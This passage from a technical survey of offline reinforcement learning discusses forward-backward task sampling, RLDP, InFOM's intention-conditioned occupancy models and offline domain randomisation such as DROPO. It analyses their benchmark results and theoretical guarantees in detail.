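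Bendib and colleagues draw tasks from the data instead. They take random stretches of recorded trajectories, sum the discounted features along each one, and scale the result to length 1. The resulting $z$ is the direction that gives that stretch the highest reward. They then fit a mixture of Gaussians to these vectors and sample training tasks from it. With 50 dimensions, this method beat uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons on three simulated robots and matched it in the other two, for an average gain of 20%. As the dimension rose to 750 and beyond, uniform sampling almost failed on two of the robots, while sampling from the data stayed fairly stable. Adding some uniform tasks to the mixture generally made the results worse.

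The gain depends on test tasks resembling recorded behaviour, as running, jumping and standing do. Bendib and colleagues note that their method may neglect feasible behaviours that are rare in the data. The demonstrators' goals therefore still affect which tasks the method trains on. If 99% of walkers had turned left, most training tasks would favour left turns, and a user who wanted the right exit would depend on the remaining 1%. The data in their experiments came from a program built to explore widely, so such gaps are less likely than in records of people at work. Even with good features, setting $z$ requires some information about the new reward, and the experiments supplied the rewards of 5,120 states for each task.

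### Good features without intentions

The methods so far learn features by modelling what agents would do in pursuit of many goals. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether this modelling is necessary. Their method, RLDP, trains an encoder so that the features of a state, together with the recorded actions, predict the features of the next few states. This step uses no goals, rewards or policies, and it doesn't require the value of any action outside the data.

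A model trained only to predict the next state's features could succeed by giving every state the same features. Common safeguards prevented this total collapse in the experiments, but the features of different states still grew more similar during training, which narrows the range of rewards the features can express. RLDP therefore adds a penalty, $\lambda\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[g(s)g(s)^\top] - I \rVert^2$, which pushes the features to vary independently. Even a small weight of $\lambda = 0.01$ improved performance significantly.

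Jajoo and colleagues compared RLDP with forward-backward representations, the related method proto successor measures (PSM), and an untrained encoder. All had 512 dimensions and learned offline from exploratory data. The table shows each method's reported scores for each robot, averaged over four tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Robot | Untrained features | Forward-backward | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
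| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point mass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
| All 16 tasks | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

The overall averages of the three trained methods are too close to rank with four runs per task. RLDP was much worse than forward-backward representations at making the walker flip (493 against 977) but better at making the quadruped jump (733 against 567). Its advantage was clearer on narrow datasets, where it beat the other methods on five of six tasks over ten runs. In an ablation, adding goal-based updates to RLDP's feature learning made the final policy worse, which supports the explanation that goal-based training suffers on narrow datasets from actions outside the data.

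Jajoo and colleagues also prove that the policy's shortfall goes to zero as the prediction loss does, if the features can express the reward and the data cover the optimal policy well enough. The bound contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Even with a coverage term of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the bound is informative only for losses below about 0.0004, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

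RLDP learns its features without intentions, but it then freezes them and trains a policy on many values of $z$, as the forward-backward method does. The results therefore cast doubt on the need for intentions when learning features, but not when learning a policy. They also don't show that RLDP can replace the ICVF, because RLDP needs recorded actions and Jajoo and colleagues did not compare the two. Next-state prediction did worse than the ICVF on Atari in 2023, but that predictor was different from RLDP's and learned from video without actions.

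## Inferring intentions with a generative model of future states

InFOM (intention-conditioned flow occupancy models), by Zheng and colleagues, infers the demonstrators' own intentions, whereas the methods of the last section prepare for tasks that a designer imposes. It first trains on a large dataset without rewards or labels. From each pair of consecutive transitions, it infers a vector $z$ that should reflect what the demonstrator was pursuing, and it learns which future states each $z$ leads to. A second dataset then supplies rewards for a new task, which the learner uses to find out which of the inferred intentions are useful.

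### An intention from two transitions

Each training example contains a state, an action, the next state and the next action, $(s,a,s',a')$. Zheng and colleagues assume that consecutive transitions share an intention, so $(s',a')$ can provide evidence about the intention behind $(s,a)$. A neural network called the *encoder* takes $(s',a')$ and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian over the intention $z$, written $p_e(z \mid s',a')$. A second network, the *occupancy model* $q_d(s_f \mid s,a,z)$, predicts the future states $s_f$ that follow $(s,a)$, given $z$. Inferring $z$ from $(s',a')$ instead of $(s,a)$ also helps to avoid overfitting.

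The two networks train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_d(s_f \mid s,a,z)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_e(z \mid s',a') \,\|\, p(z)\right)\right],$$

where the prior $p(z)$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 128 or 512 dimensions. The first term is high when $z$ helps to predict the future. The second is a penalty on codes that stray from the prior. For $\lambda \ge 1$ the whole expression is an *evidence lower bound*: it can't exceed the average log-likelihood of the future states with $z$ averaged out, so raising it pushes up a floor under that likelihood. The weights that Zheng and colleagues settled on were much smaller, between 0.005 and 0.2. They argue that any non-negative weight is acceptable because rescaling the inputs has the same effect.

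### Learning where an intention leads

The future states may form several separate clusters, such as the two exits of the corridor, so the occupancy model has to represent more than an average. InFOM uses *flow matching*, which draws a straight line $x_t = (1-t)\epsilon + t x$ from a random noise vector $\epsilon$ to a real state $x$. A network $v$ learns the velocity along such lines, $x - \epsilon$, from the position $x_t$ and the time $t$. Where many lines pass through the same point, it learns their average velocity. To generate a new state, the method starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocities in ten small steps, so different starting points can end up in different clusters.

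The simplest training targets would be later states from the same recording, but then the model could never combine recordings. InFOM instead uses the fact that an intention's occupancy measure obeys a recursive equation:

$$p(s_f \mid s,a,z) = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_s(s_f) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[p(s_f \mid s',a',z)\right].$$

Here $\delta_s$ puts all its probability on the current state. The training loss has the same two parts, $(1-\gamma)L_{\text{current}} + \gamma L_{\text{future}}$, with

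$$L_{\text{current}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(t, s^t, s, a, z) - (s - \epsilon)\rVert^2,$$

$$L_{\text{future}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(t, \bar s_f^{\,t}, s, a, z) - \bar v(t, \bar s_f^{\,t}, s', a', z)\rVert^2.$$

The first part trains the model to generate the current state. The second trains the model at $(s,a)$ to match the velocities of a slowly updated copy of the network, $\bar v$, along the path from noise to a future state $\bar s_f$. The copy generates this future state from the next pair $(s',a')$. The superscript $t$ marks the point on the line between noise and the state. This is a *temporal-difference* loss, which fits a prediction to a later prediction.

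Suppose one recording runs from a school past a crossing to a park, another runs from a house past the same crossing to a station, and both contain the same action at the crossing. The model's prediction at the crossing draws on both recordings, so its prediction from the school can include the station. The loss uses the recorded next action rather than a hypothetical better one, so it avoids the extrapolation error of Q-learning.

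The second part of the loss can also carry an intention back to earlier positions. One step before the corridor's junction, the next pair in the record is either (junction, right) or (junction, left), and the encoder can give these pairs different codes, $z_R$ and $z_L$. Under $z_R$, walking on leads to the right exit and is worth 0.81, compared with 0.324 for the pooled walkers. One step earlier, the next pair is the same for every walker, whatever their goal. If the encoder's output for that pair spreads over the whole prior, training there will include $z_R$, and the target for $z_R$ will be a future that ends at the right exit. The value is then 0.729, compared with 0.292 for the pooled walkers. But if the encoder gives that pair a narrow code, training never combines $z_R$ with that position, and the prediction is extrapolation. The KL penalty therefore also helps by making the codes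 of different pairs overlap.

### From future states to a policy

Fine-tuning on the new task has four parts, which run together:

1. Fit a network that predicts the reward $r(s)$ from the dataset with rewards.
2. For a recorded pair $(s,a)$, draw $z$ from the prior, generate $N = 16$ future states, and average their predicted rewards to get $\bar r$. The estimated value is $Q_z(s,a) = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$.

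3. Fit a single function $Q(s,a)$, the *critic*, to an upper expectile of $Q_z(s,a)$ over $z$, with a parameter between 0.9 and 0.99.
4. Train a policy to maximise $Q(s,a^\pi) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $a^\pi$ is the policy's action and $a$ the recorded one. The second term keeps the policy close to the data.

The third step replaces the maximum in *generalised policy improvement* with an expectile, and Zheng and colleagues call the result *implicit* generalised policy improvement. The original method picks, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of several known policies, which gives a policy at least as good as each of them. InFOM has infinitely many values of $z$, so a maximum over a finite sample could miss good ones. Improving the policy against that maximum would also require differentiating through all ten generation steps, which is unstable. With a perfect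 occupancy model, unlimited samples and an expectile parameter approaching 1, the critic approaches the value of the best intention in the data. The final policy can be optimal only if pre-training captured an intention suited to the task.

Sixteen samples give a noisy value estimate when rewards are rare. Let $\gamma = 0.99$, and suppose that one goal state gives a reward of 1 and makes up 1% of the discounted future. The true value is 1. The samples miss the goal 85% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and a single hit gives 6.25. The estimates are right on average, but their expectile at 0.9 is about 4.1 even if every $z$ leads to the same future, because the expectile cannot distinguish a good intention from a lucky sample. An action that earns a steady 0.03 per step would look worse, although its true value is 3. Zheng and colleagues found that raising the number of samples $N$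 gave better returns on some tasks and steadier returns on others, and they chose 16 as a compromise between performance and computation.

The fourth step has the same averaging problem as imitation. The policy is a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of 1 and a mean $m$, so $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is $-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(a-m)^2$ plus a constant, which pulls $m$ towards the average recorded action. For the drivers who steered to $-1$ or $+1$ around an obstacle, moving $m$ from 0 to 1 lowers this term by $\alpha/2$ on average. With the $\alpha$ of 0.3 used for the running robots, the critic's value has to be only 0.15 higher at 1 than at 0 to offset this. With the 300 used in two manipulation domains, it has to be 150 higher, which is more than the 100 that an extra reward of 1 at every future step would add. The term is still necessary, since results were worse without it. Zheng and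 colleagues leave for future work policies that can represent several routes.

### Results on forty tasks

The evaluation covers 36 tasks in which the learner observes the simulator's state and 4 in which it sees only images. Sixteen come from the ExORL benchmark, where three running or walking robots and a robot arm called jaco each have four tasks. The others come from OGBench, where an arm moves cubes, opens drawers and presses buttons. There are eight baselines, four of which also run on images. The main results are a median 1.8-fold improvement in return and a 36% higher success rate.

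The domain averages below come from the published task scores. IQL stands for implicit Q-learning. MBPO learns a one-step model of the environment and trains a policy on transitions generated by that model.

| Domain | InFOM | Leading baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (return) | 177 | 259 (MBPO) |
| Walker (return) | 381 | 309 (MBPO) |
| Quadruped (return) | 512 | 539 (MBPO) |
| Jaco arm (return) | 727 | 68 (IQL) |
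| One cube (success, %) | 78 | 88 (MBPO) |
| Two cubes (success, %) | 11 | 4 (IQL) |
| Scene (success, %) | 32 | 14 (IQL) |
| Button puzzle (success, %) | 18 | 5 (MBPO) |

Zheng and colleagues write once that InFOM matches or beats the baselines on six of eight domains, and once that it does so on seven of nine. The counts agree if the image tasks are the ninth domain and the quadruped, where InFOM was about 5% behind, counts as a match. The two clear losses are the single cube and the cheetah, where all eight baselines had a higher average. InFOM's results also varied widely between runs on the cheetah's walking tasks.

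The 36% is a relative gain. Over the 20 state-based manipulation tasks, InFOM succeeded about 35% of the time and the strongest baselines about 26%. On the four image-based tasks, it beat the best baseline by 31% overall, though a forward-backward baseline did better on one of them, 75% to 72%.

Zheng and colleagues describe the jaco result as a 20-fold improvement, which is consistent with a comparison to the average of the eight baselines. The improvement over the best baseline is about 11-fold. Jaco also strongly affects the overall return. Across the other three ExORL robots, InFOM averages 357, slightly below MBPO's 369. Zheng and colleagues suspect that jaco's sparse rewards and large state space made the baselines perform poorly, and when they gave one baseline a denser reward, the gap narrowed considerably.

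These benchmarks test robustness to hidden goals indirectly. An exploration program collected the ExORL data and a noisy expert program collected the OGBench data, so neither contains the behaviour of many people with different aims. The experiment that comes closest used RT-1, a set of 73,499 recordings of a real robot following commands to pick, place and move 17 objects. InFOM beat the best of three baselines by 34% at picking up a can in simulation. The experiment used the same recordings for pre-training and fine-tuning, and did not include a version of InFOM without intentions.

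### Do the intentions help?

Zheng and colleagues removed $z$ from InFOM on two tasks, a quadruped jumping task and a manipulation task. Without $z$, the model predicts the future of the pooled demonstrators, and the policy improves on their average behaviour. The full InFOM did significantly better on both.

A broader comparison gives less favourable results. In *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting*, Uhrich, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) reran InFOM with and without intentions on all 16 ExORL tasks, after tuning the discount factor for each robot. They also built a variant with a *drifting* model, which turns noise into a future state in a single step. Training moves the generated states towards target states and away from one another. The table shows average returns, with jaco returns on their original scale (Zheng and colleagues multiply them by 4).

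| Robot | Flow, with $z$ | Flow, without $z$ | Drifting, with $z$ | Drifting, without $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 305 | 296 | 331 | 266 |
| Walker | 364 | 466 | 474 | 390 |
| Quadruped | 458 | 443 | 592 | 682 |
| Jaco | 175 | 153 | 201 | 161 |
| Average | 326 | 340 | 400 | 375 |

With flow matching, the version without intentions had the higher average score. When the jaco scores are multiplied by 4, the averages are almost equal, at 457 with intentions and 454 without. Intentions helped on 9 of the 16 tasks, including the quadruped jump task that Zheng and colleagues chose for their ablation, but hurt on all four walker tasks. With drifting, intentions helped on three of the four robots. Uhrich and colleagues conclude that the gains are modest and need careful tuning.

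The rerun also helps to explain the jaco result. Without intentions, the flow model kept 87% of InFOM's score there, while the best baseline in the original experiments would reach only 17%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from predicting distant states, regardless of which intention led to them. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal et al., 2026) also trains an occupancy model on pooled data. It uses the model to give a goal-reaching learner more informative rewards, and reports a 2.2-fold improvement across 13 tasks.

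Uhrich and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty in a drifting model from 0.1 to 100. Returns increased with the penalty weight for every robot. A heavy penalty limits how much information $z$ can carry, so they suggest that the best codes may carry almost none. On the quadruped, their best intention-conditioned version with direct policy training drew only one random $z$ at a time, so it never chose between intentions. The trend may also come from overlap between codes, which the corridor example needs for an intention to spread backwards. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

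In the same study, forward-backward representations, a different kind of model, scored about twice as high as InFOM on two robots, averaging 631 on the cheetah and 780 on the walker, but they scored only 2 on jaco. The forward-backward baseline in the original InFOM paper averaged about 199 on the cheetah and 264 on the walker. Although the implementations and fine-tuning differed, the approach can probably do better than that baseline suggested.

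The expectile has stronger support, at least for flow models. Zheng and colleagues compared it with ordinary generalised policy improvement, which takes the maximum over 32 sampled intentions. With the expectile, InFOM performed 44% better on the two ablation tasks, with an eighth of the variance. (Their project page gives these figures for a comparison with one-step policy improvement, but in the paper they explicitly refer to the maximum.) The advantage disappears with drifting models. Because these models' single-step generator is easy to differentiate, Uhrich and colleagues could train the policy directly on predicted rewards, taking the best of up to ten sampled intentions where the model had them. This matched or beat the separate critic in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 50%, and made fine-tuning 2.4 times as fast as InFOM's, but pre-training took longer.

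### Data and training speed

Zheng and colleagues varied the amount of pre-training and fine-tuning data. On two ExORL tasks, returns rose as the pre-training set grew from 1,000 to a million transitions, which they attribute to fewer unfamiliar intentions at fine-tuning time. On two manipulation tasks, success rose steadily as the fine-tuning set grew from 5,000 to 500,000, which they attribute to more accurate reward predictions.

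Testing the first explanation requires separating the quantity of data from its variety. Zheng and colleagues divided the state space into a fine grid and counted the cells that each dataset visited. This count correlated with dataset size, at 0.76 on average. That supports using size as a rough proxy for variety, but the experiment never changed one while holding the other fixed. It also didn't count intentions, so a dataset could visit many more cells while its demonstrators pursued the same few goals. The size experiments had no baselines, so they show that InFOM benefits from more data, but not that it needs less data than other methods.

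InFOM's performance depends heavily on the quality of the fine-tuning data. When Zheng and colleagues kept only transitions with rewards below the 20th percentile, InFOM retained 9% of its original performance. With a cut-off at the 80th percentile, it retained 85%. Broad pre-training evidently does not make up for a fine-tuning set without good examples. The penalty that keeps the policy close to the data may be part of the reason, because during fine-tuning it keeps the policy close to poor transitions.

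On cheetah running and quadruped jumping, where its final results were similar to the baselines', InFOM learned in fewer training updates than methods that had pre-trained only a cloned policy, state features, a one-step model or a classifier of future states. It needed about as many updates as the forward-backward baseline. These counts don't measure how much data each method needed, because every method could reuse the same 500,000 transitions without limit. Each InFOM update also takes a lot of computation, because generating sixteen future states at ten steps each requires 160 network evaluations for every state-action pair in the batch.

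### Goals, single actions and luck

If $z$ does carry information, it need not be about a goal. The occupancy model already receives $(s,a)$, so the pair $(s',a')$ adds only the next state and the demonstrator's next action. The demonstrator's intention influences $a'$, but $s'$ depends only on chance given $(s,a)$, if the state records everything that affects outcomes.

One action is often weak evidence about a distant goal. In the wide hall from the section on recovering goals, a single step to the right raises the probability that a walker wants the right exit only from 0.4 to 0.727. A clustering method, by contrast, can combine evidence from many steps. The temporal-difference loss can spread the meaning of a code along a route, but it does not force the code for turning right at one junction to match the code for the next turn towards the same destination. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge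 that adjacent pairs may not capture the original intention and suggest encoding longer stretches of a trajectory.

Their evidence that $z$ captures intentions is mostly visual. They plotted the codes along a trajectory in which an arm picks up a block and places it elsewhere. InFOM's codes formed clear clusters for the two stages, while the codes from two earlier methods, forward-backward representations and HILP, were mixed together. However, picking and placing are stages of one task, not the goals of different users. The encoder also receives the arm's position, which differs between the two stages, so a code for position alone could produce the same clusters. They did not score the codes against known goals, as was done in the clustering studies.

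In a separate test on two tasks, InFOM predicted future states with a lower error than the same two alternatives, measured as the average squared distance between each prediction and each state in the recording. This measure favours predictions near the average and penalises spread even when the spread is correct, so it is a poor test of whether a model separates several possible futures. After fine-tuning, InFOM did better than both alternatives on three of four tasks.

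Two further ablations are hard to reconcile with the idea that $z$ labels a user's goal. In the first, Zheng and colleagues replaced the continuous codes with a set of 256 discrete ones. Performance fell by 11% on two ExORL tasks and by 78% on two manipulation tasks, although 256 codes should be plenty for the handful of goals in a cube task. Perhaps $z$ stores finer details, such as positions, or discrete codes are harder to train. In the second, drawing $z$ from the encoder instead of the prior during fine-tuning changed performance by only 7%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that InFOM can handle unfamiliar codes, but the change would also be small if the codes carried little information.

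Chance is a more serious problem, because it can make the learned values wrong. When outcomes are random, encoding the outcome helps to predict the future, so training will favour it as much as encoding a goal. For the coin-flip machine, $z$ would separate wins from losses, and the expectile would again overvalue playing. Unlike Ghosh and colleagues' method, InFOM has the recorded actions, but they do not help once $z$ encodes the outcome. The guarantee of generalised policy improvement also fails, because it applies to the values of real policies and no policy can ensure that a coin flip is won. A heavier KL penalty would reduce the bias, but $z$ would then carry less information about goals.

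*Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (Ki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that infers a code for each unrecorded action from a state and its successor. Ki and colleagues prove that improving a policy over these codes also improves the real policy, but the proof explicitly requires deterministic dynamics. It also requires the policy to use only recorded combinations of state and code, each of which identifies a single successor. If outcomes are random, the same action may lead to a different successor from the one used to infer its code. In that case, they can only bound the error by the size of the mismatch.

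No published experiment tests whether InFOM encodes luck as intention. The simulated robots in both benchmarks follow essentially deterministic physics, so there is little luck to encode. Uhrich and colleagues used the same robots and did not examine what $z$ contains. A test would need demonstrators with known goals and an environment with adjustable randomness. If increasing the randomness while keeping the goals fixed made InFOM's value estimates exceed its policy's actual returns, then $z$ probably encodes luck.

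## Domain randomisation over hidden dynamics

InFOM and the methods before it deal mainly with unrecorded goals, and most of them assume that actions have the same effects throughout the dataset. That assumption fails if the corridor floor is icy on some days. *Domain randomisation* starts from a simulator instead of a dataset. It trains one policy across many simulated environments, with new values for hidden parameters such as friction or mass at the start of every episode. The hope is that the policy will then work in the real environment, whose parameters nobody knows. (UBER's random reward functions apply a similar idea to goals.)

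*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early success from 2017, in which an object detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Randomising dynamics proved harder. In 2018, a policy trained this way transferred to a four-legged robot only after engineers had also improved the simulation of the motors. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the technique outside robotics, to software agents that call tools, with noisy text, failed requests and irrelevant tools in place of friction and mass.

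### One policy for several possible worlds

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model the technique as a *latent MDP*. This is a contextual MDP in which nature draws each episode's hidden MDP, $\mathcal{M}$, from a probability distribution $\nu$. Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\pi_{DR} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim \nu}\left[V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}}(s_1)\right].$$

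Earlier transitions are evidence about which MDP was drawn, just as a slip is evidence that the floor is icy, so the best policy generally uses the whole history.

Suppose a bold action gives a reward of 1 in world A and 0 in world B, while a safe action gives 0.6 in both. For a single decision, the bold action's expected reward equals the probability of A. With a 50/50 prior, that is 0.5, so the policy takes the safe action. With a 90/10 prior favouring A, it is 0.9, so the policy takes the bold action and gets no reward if the world is B. The choice depends entirely on the prior $\nu$, which a designer may have picked without any data from the real world.

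Suppose the agent makes the same choice $H$ times in the same world and sees each payoff. It can try the bold action once and switch to the safe one if it gets nothing. This earns $H$ in world A and $0.6(H-1)$ in world B. Under the 50/50 prior the average is $0.8H - 0.3$, which beats always playing safe as soon as $H = 2$. Compared with an agent that knows the world, it loses 0.6 in total in world B, however long the episode. A policy without memory has to use the same mix of actions at every step, so it loses at least $0.24H$ in one of the two worlds.

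The prior still matters when episodes are short. If world A has probability $p$, one bold trial is worthwhile only when $H$ exceeds $1.5(1-p)/p$, which requires at least 14 steps for $p = 0.1$ and 149 steps for $p = 0.01$. If $p = 0$, the trial is never worthwhile.

This policy uses history differently from the clones that relied too heavily on their own first action. It trains on the consequences of its own actions, so training does not teach it to treat those actions as an expert's.

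### How far short the policy can fall

Chen and colleagues measure the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between the best possible return in the real environment $\mathcal{M}^*$ and the policy's return there. They assume $\mathcal{M}^*$ is one of $M$ equally likely simulators. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed the episode length $H$.

The argument starts with a simple policy that would work in any of the simulators. It visits the states and actions where the simulators' predictions differ, rules out the simulators that predict badly, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose this policy has a gap of at most $C$ in every simulator. The domain-randomised policy has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most $C$. No gap is negative, and the real environment has weight $1/M$ in the average, so the gap there is at most $MC$.

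The argument requires mistakes to be reversible, meaning that some policy can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average. If the first choice between bold and safe could not be undone during the episode, memory would be useless and the gap could grow in proportion to $H$.

The size of the gap then depends on whether the simulators are *separated*. This means that for any two of them, there is at least one state and action for which their next-state probabilities differ by at least $\delta$ in total. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten the original result for this case and restate the bounds as

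$$O\left(M^3 \log(MH)\right) \text{ if separated}, \qquad O\left(\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right) \text{ if not}.$$

In both cases, the loss per step goes to zero as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that for some sets of simulators, every policy has a gap of order at least $\sqrt{DMH}$, so growth with $\sqrt{H}$ is unavoidable in general.

The bounds are of little use for estimating the size of the gap in practice. With all constants and $D$ set to 1, the second bound for ten simulators falls below the trivial limit of $H$ only after about 11,700 steps. The short form of the first bound leaves out a factor of $1/\delta^4$, which is 10,000 for $\delta = 0.1$.

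Friction and mass vary continuously, so there are usually infinitely many simulators, and the chance of drawing exactly the right one is zero. In this case, Chen and colleagues require returns to vary smoothly among simulators close to the real environment. The main term of their bound is divided by the probability that $\nu$ assigns to those nearby simulators. If only 1% of draws resemble the real environment, this term is 100 times as large as it would be if all of them did. This is a reason to use data to choose the distribution.

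Two further assumptions limit these results. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all known bounds of this kind seem to require at least a finite set of actions, although most robots have continuous controls. The real environment must also be in the simulated set, or close enough to it. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment, yet the policy with the best average return breaks a safety limit there. A separate approach is to train for the worst simulator instead of the average.

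Chen and colleagues say that their results extend easily to hidden parameters that change the rewards. When the goal is hidden, though, the policy needs evidence that depends on the goal. A longer history does not help if a visitor to the corridor never reacts to where the policy takes them.

### Fitting the distribution to recorded data

Ordinary domain randomisation ignores any existing dataset and, as Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, point out, relies on manually chosen parameters and ranges. *Offline domain randomisation* estimates the distribution from recorded transitions. Let $\xi$ be the vector of simulator parameters and $p_\phi(\xi)$ a distribution over them, usually a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, so that $\phi = (\mu, \Sigma)$. The method chooses $\phi$ by maximum likelihood:

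$$\max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)\right].$$

A policy then trains in the simulator with parameters drawn from the fitted distribution. The records don't need to include rewards, and the demonstrators may have been doing a different task. Their goals still affect which parameters can be estimated from the data, because an object's friction, for example, can't be estimated if no demonstrator moved it.

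Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, turned this idea into a practical method for robots. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw $K$ parameter vectors from the current distribution.
2. For each recorded transition, put the simulator in the recorded state with each of the $K$ parameter vectors, and replay the recorded action.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the $K$ resulting states, and add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the diagonal of the covariance. Then calculate the log-likelihood of the real next state under a Gaussian with these values.
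4. Adjust the means and variances of the parameters to increase the total log-likelihood.

The last step uses a gradient-free search, so the simulator can be a black box. The number $\varepsilon$ represents measurement noise. If it is too small, DROPO treats noise as variation in the dynamics and fits too wide a distribution. If it is too large, DROPO treats all variation as noise and the distribution shrinks to a point. Tiboni and colleagues raise $\varepsilon$ until the simulated states stop getting noticeably closer to the real ones.

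An earlier method, DROID, minimises the squared distance between simulated and recorded trajectories. This objective always favours a single parameter vector, because the average error over several vectors can't be lower than the error of the best one. A likelihood objective can favour a spread of vectors if the recorded outcomes vary more than a single vector would predict.

Tiboni and colleagues tested this on a simulated hopping robot. From 1,000 noiseless transitions with fixed body masses, DROPO recovered all four masses to the nearest gram, and the fitted spread fell to the lowest value allowed. In a second dataset, three of the masses changed every 25 transitions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 kg. DROPO recovered both the averages and the spread, while DROID returned distributions with almost no spread.

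In a third test, the simulated torso was 1 kg too light, and the methods could adjust only the other masses. No single set of values reproduced the data, so DROPO widened the distributions to standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.8 kg. Policies trained on these distributions did almost as well in the correct environment as a policy trained there. But the data came from one robot with fixed masses. A wide fitted distribution can therefore mean either that the data mix several environments or that the simulator models a single environment incorrectly.

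A simulated box-pushing task comes closest to a dataset with hidden contexts. The box's mass, friction and centre of mass changed after each of 50 short episodes. Policies trained on DROPO's distribution performed about as well as policies trained on the true one. Policies trained on DROID's distribution did noticeably worse, and even policies trained on wide, untuned ranges beat them. DROPO still underestimated some of the variation, estimating the standard deviation of the mass at 0.11 kg when the true value was 0.3 kg.

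On real robots the evidence for randomising is weaker. When an arm had to hit a hockey puck towards a target, DROPO and DROID performed about equally well. The arm chose the whole swing in advance, so it could not react to what it observed. When a different arm pushed an unevenly loaded box, DROPO fitted its distribution to a single hand-guided movement of 13 seconds and consistently did best. But the fitted standard deviations for the mass and both friction coefficients were less than 1% of their means. The policy therefore trained on nearly fixed values of these parameters, and DROPO's advantage over DROID probably came mostly from better estimates of the means.

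The method also needs a simulator whose parameters include the relevant hidden variables. The user has to choose these variables, and searching over many of them takes a lot of computation. The largest experiment had 18 of them.

### Why the fitted distribution collapses

DROPO came without a proof that its estimates approach the truth. Fickinger and colleagues supply one for the general maximum-likelihood method. Let $\xi^*$ be the parameters of the real environment. Their first theorem makes four assumptions:

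- The simulator's transition probabilities (or densities) are bounded and vary continuously with $\xi$.
- The candidate values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ form a closed and bounded set.
- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution.
- Only the distribution with all its mass at $\xi^*$ reproduces the real transition probabilities on the states and actions in the data. This is the *identifiability* assumption.

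Under these assumptions, the estimate converges in probability to $\phi^* = (\xi^*, 0)$ as the number of transitions grows. The second theorem also assumes that the log-likelihood of a transition never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in $\phi$. With this assumption, the convergence is almost sure, meaning that it occurs with probability 1.

The reason is that the expected log-likelihood equals a constant minus the average KL divergence between the real transition probabilities and those of the fitted mixture. It is highest when the two agree, and by the identifiability assumption only the point at $\xi^*$ achieves this. Fickinger and colleagues can relax some of the assumptions. In the first theorem, for example, they can replace the minimum probability with a weaker condition that limits how often very improbable transitions occur. Neither theorem establishes how much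 data is enough.

The zero in $(\xi^*, 0)$ is the covariance. Every transition comes from the same real environment, so the randomisation disappears with enough data. Removing it is right if the policy will operate in that environment, but the method is then ordinary parameter estimation. The theorems do not cover datasets that pool several environments, as datasets with hidden contexts do.

In the two-world example, suppose 90% of recorded days were in world A and the demonstrators chose between bold and safe at random. With enough data, maximum likelihood correctly gives A a probability of 0.9. For a single decision, a policy that optimises the average return then chooses bold and earns nothing on the other 10% of days.

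**When demonstrators know which world they are in, the fitted distribution over worlds is wrong.** Suppose they act boldly in A and safely in B. Every bold action in the records then has a reward of 1, while safe actions have a reward of 0.6 in both worlds and so provide no evidence about which world produced them. Maximum likelihood gives A a probability of 1, even if A is rare. As with the locked door in the corridor example, a policy trained on this distribution never sees a bold action fail, so it has no chance to learn to switch to safe actions when one does.

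If instead all the demonstrators play safe, every probability of A fits the records equally well. Fickinger and colleagues' third theorem covers this kind of ambiguity for data from one environment. Without the identifiability assumption, the estimate approaches the set of distributions that fit the data equally well, but the theorem does not determine which of them the method will return.

The fitted distribution can also be narrow when the dataset is small, because its width reflects variation in the data rather than uncertainty. For example, if the only record is of a bold action that earned a reward of 1, the maximum likelihood estimate is that every day is in world A. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the proportion of days in world A would estimate two-thirds.

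Finally, the likelihood scores each transition separately, although all transitions in an episode share a context. Single turns at a junction could not distinguish walkers with fixed goals from walkers who choose at random. In the same way, single steps cannot distinguish a floor that always causes slips half the time from one that is completely icy on half the days, but whole episodes can. A better objective for mixed data would therefore average over $\xi$ once per episode:

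$$\sum_{\text{episodes}} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[\prod_t P_\xi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right].$$

DROPO could recover the changing masses without this because the simulated physics was essentially deterministic, so different outcomes of the same action could only come from different masses.

### One model trained on many layouts

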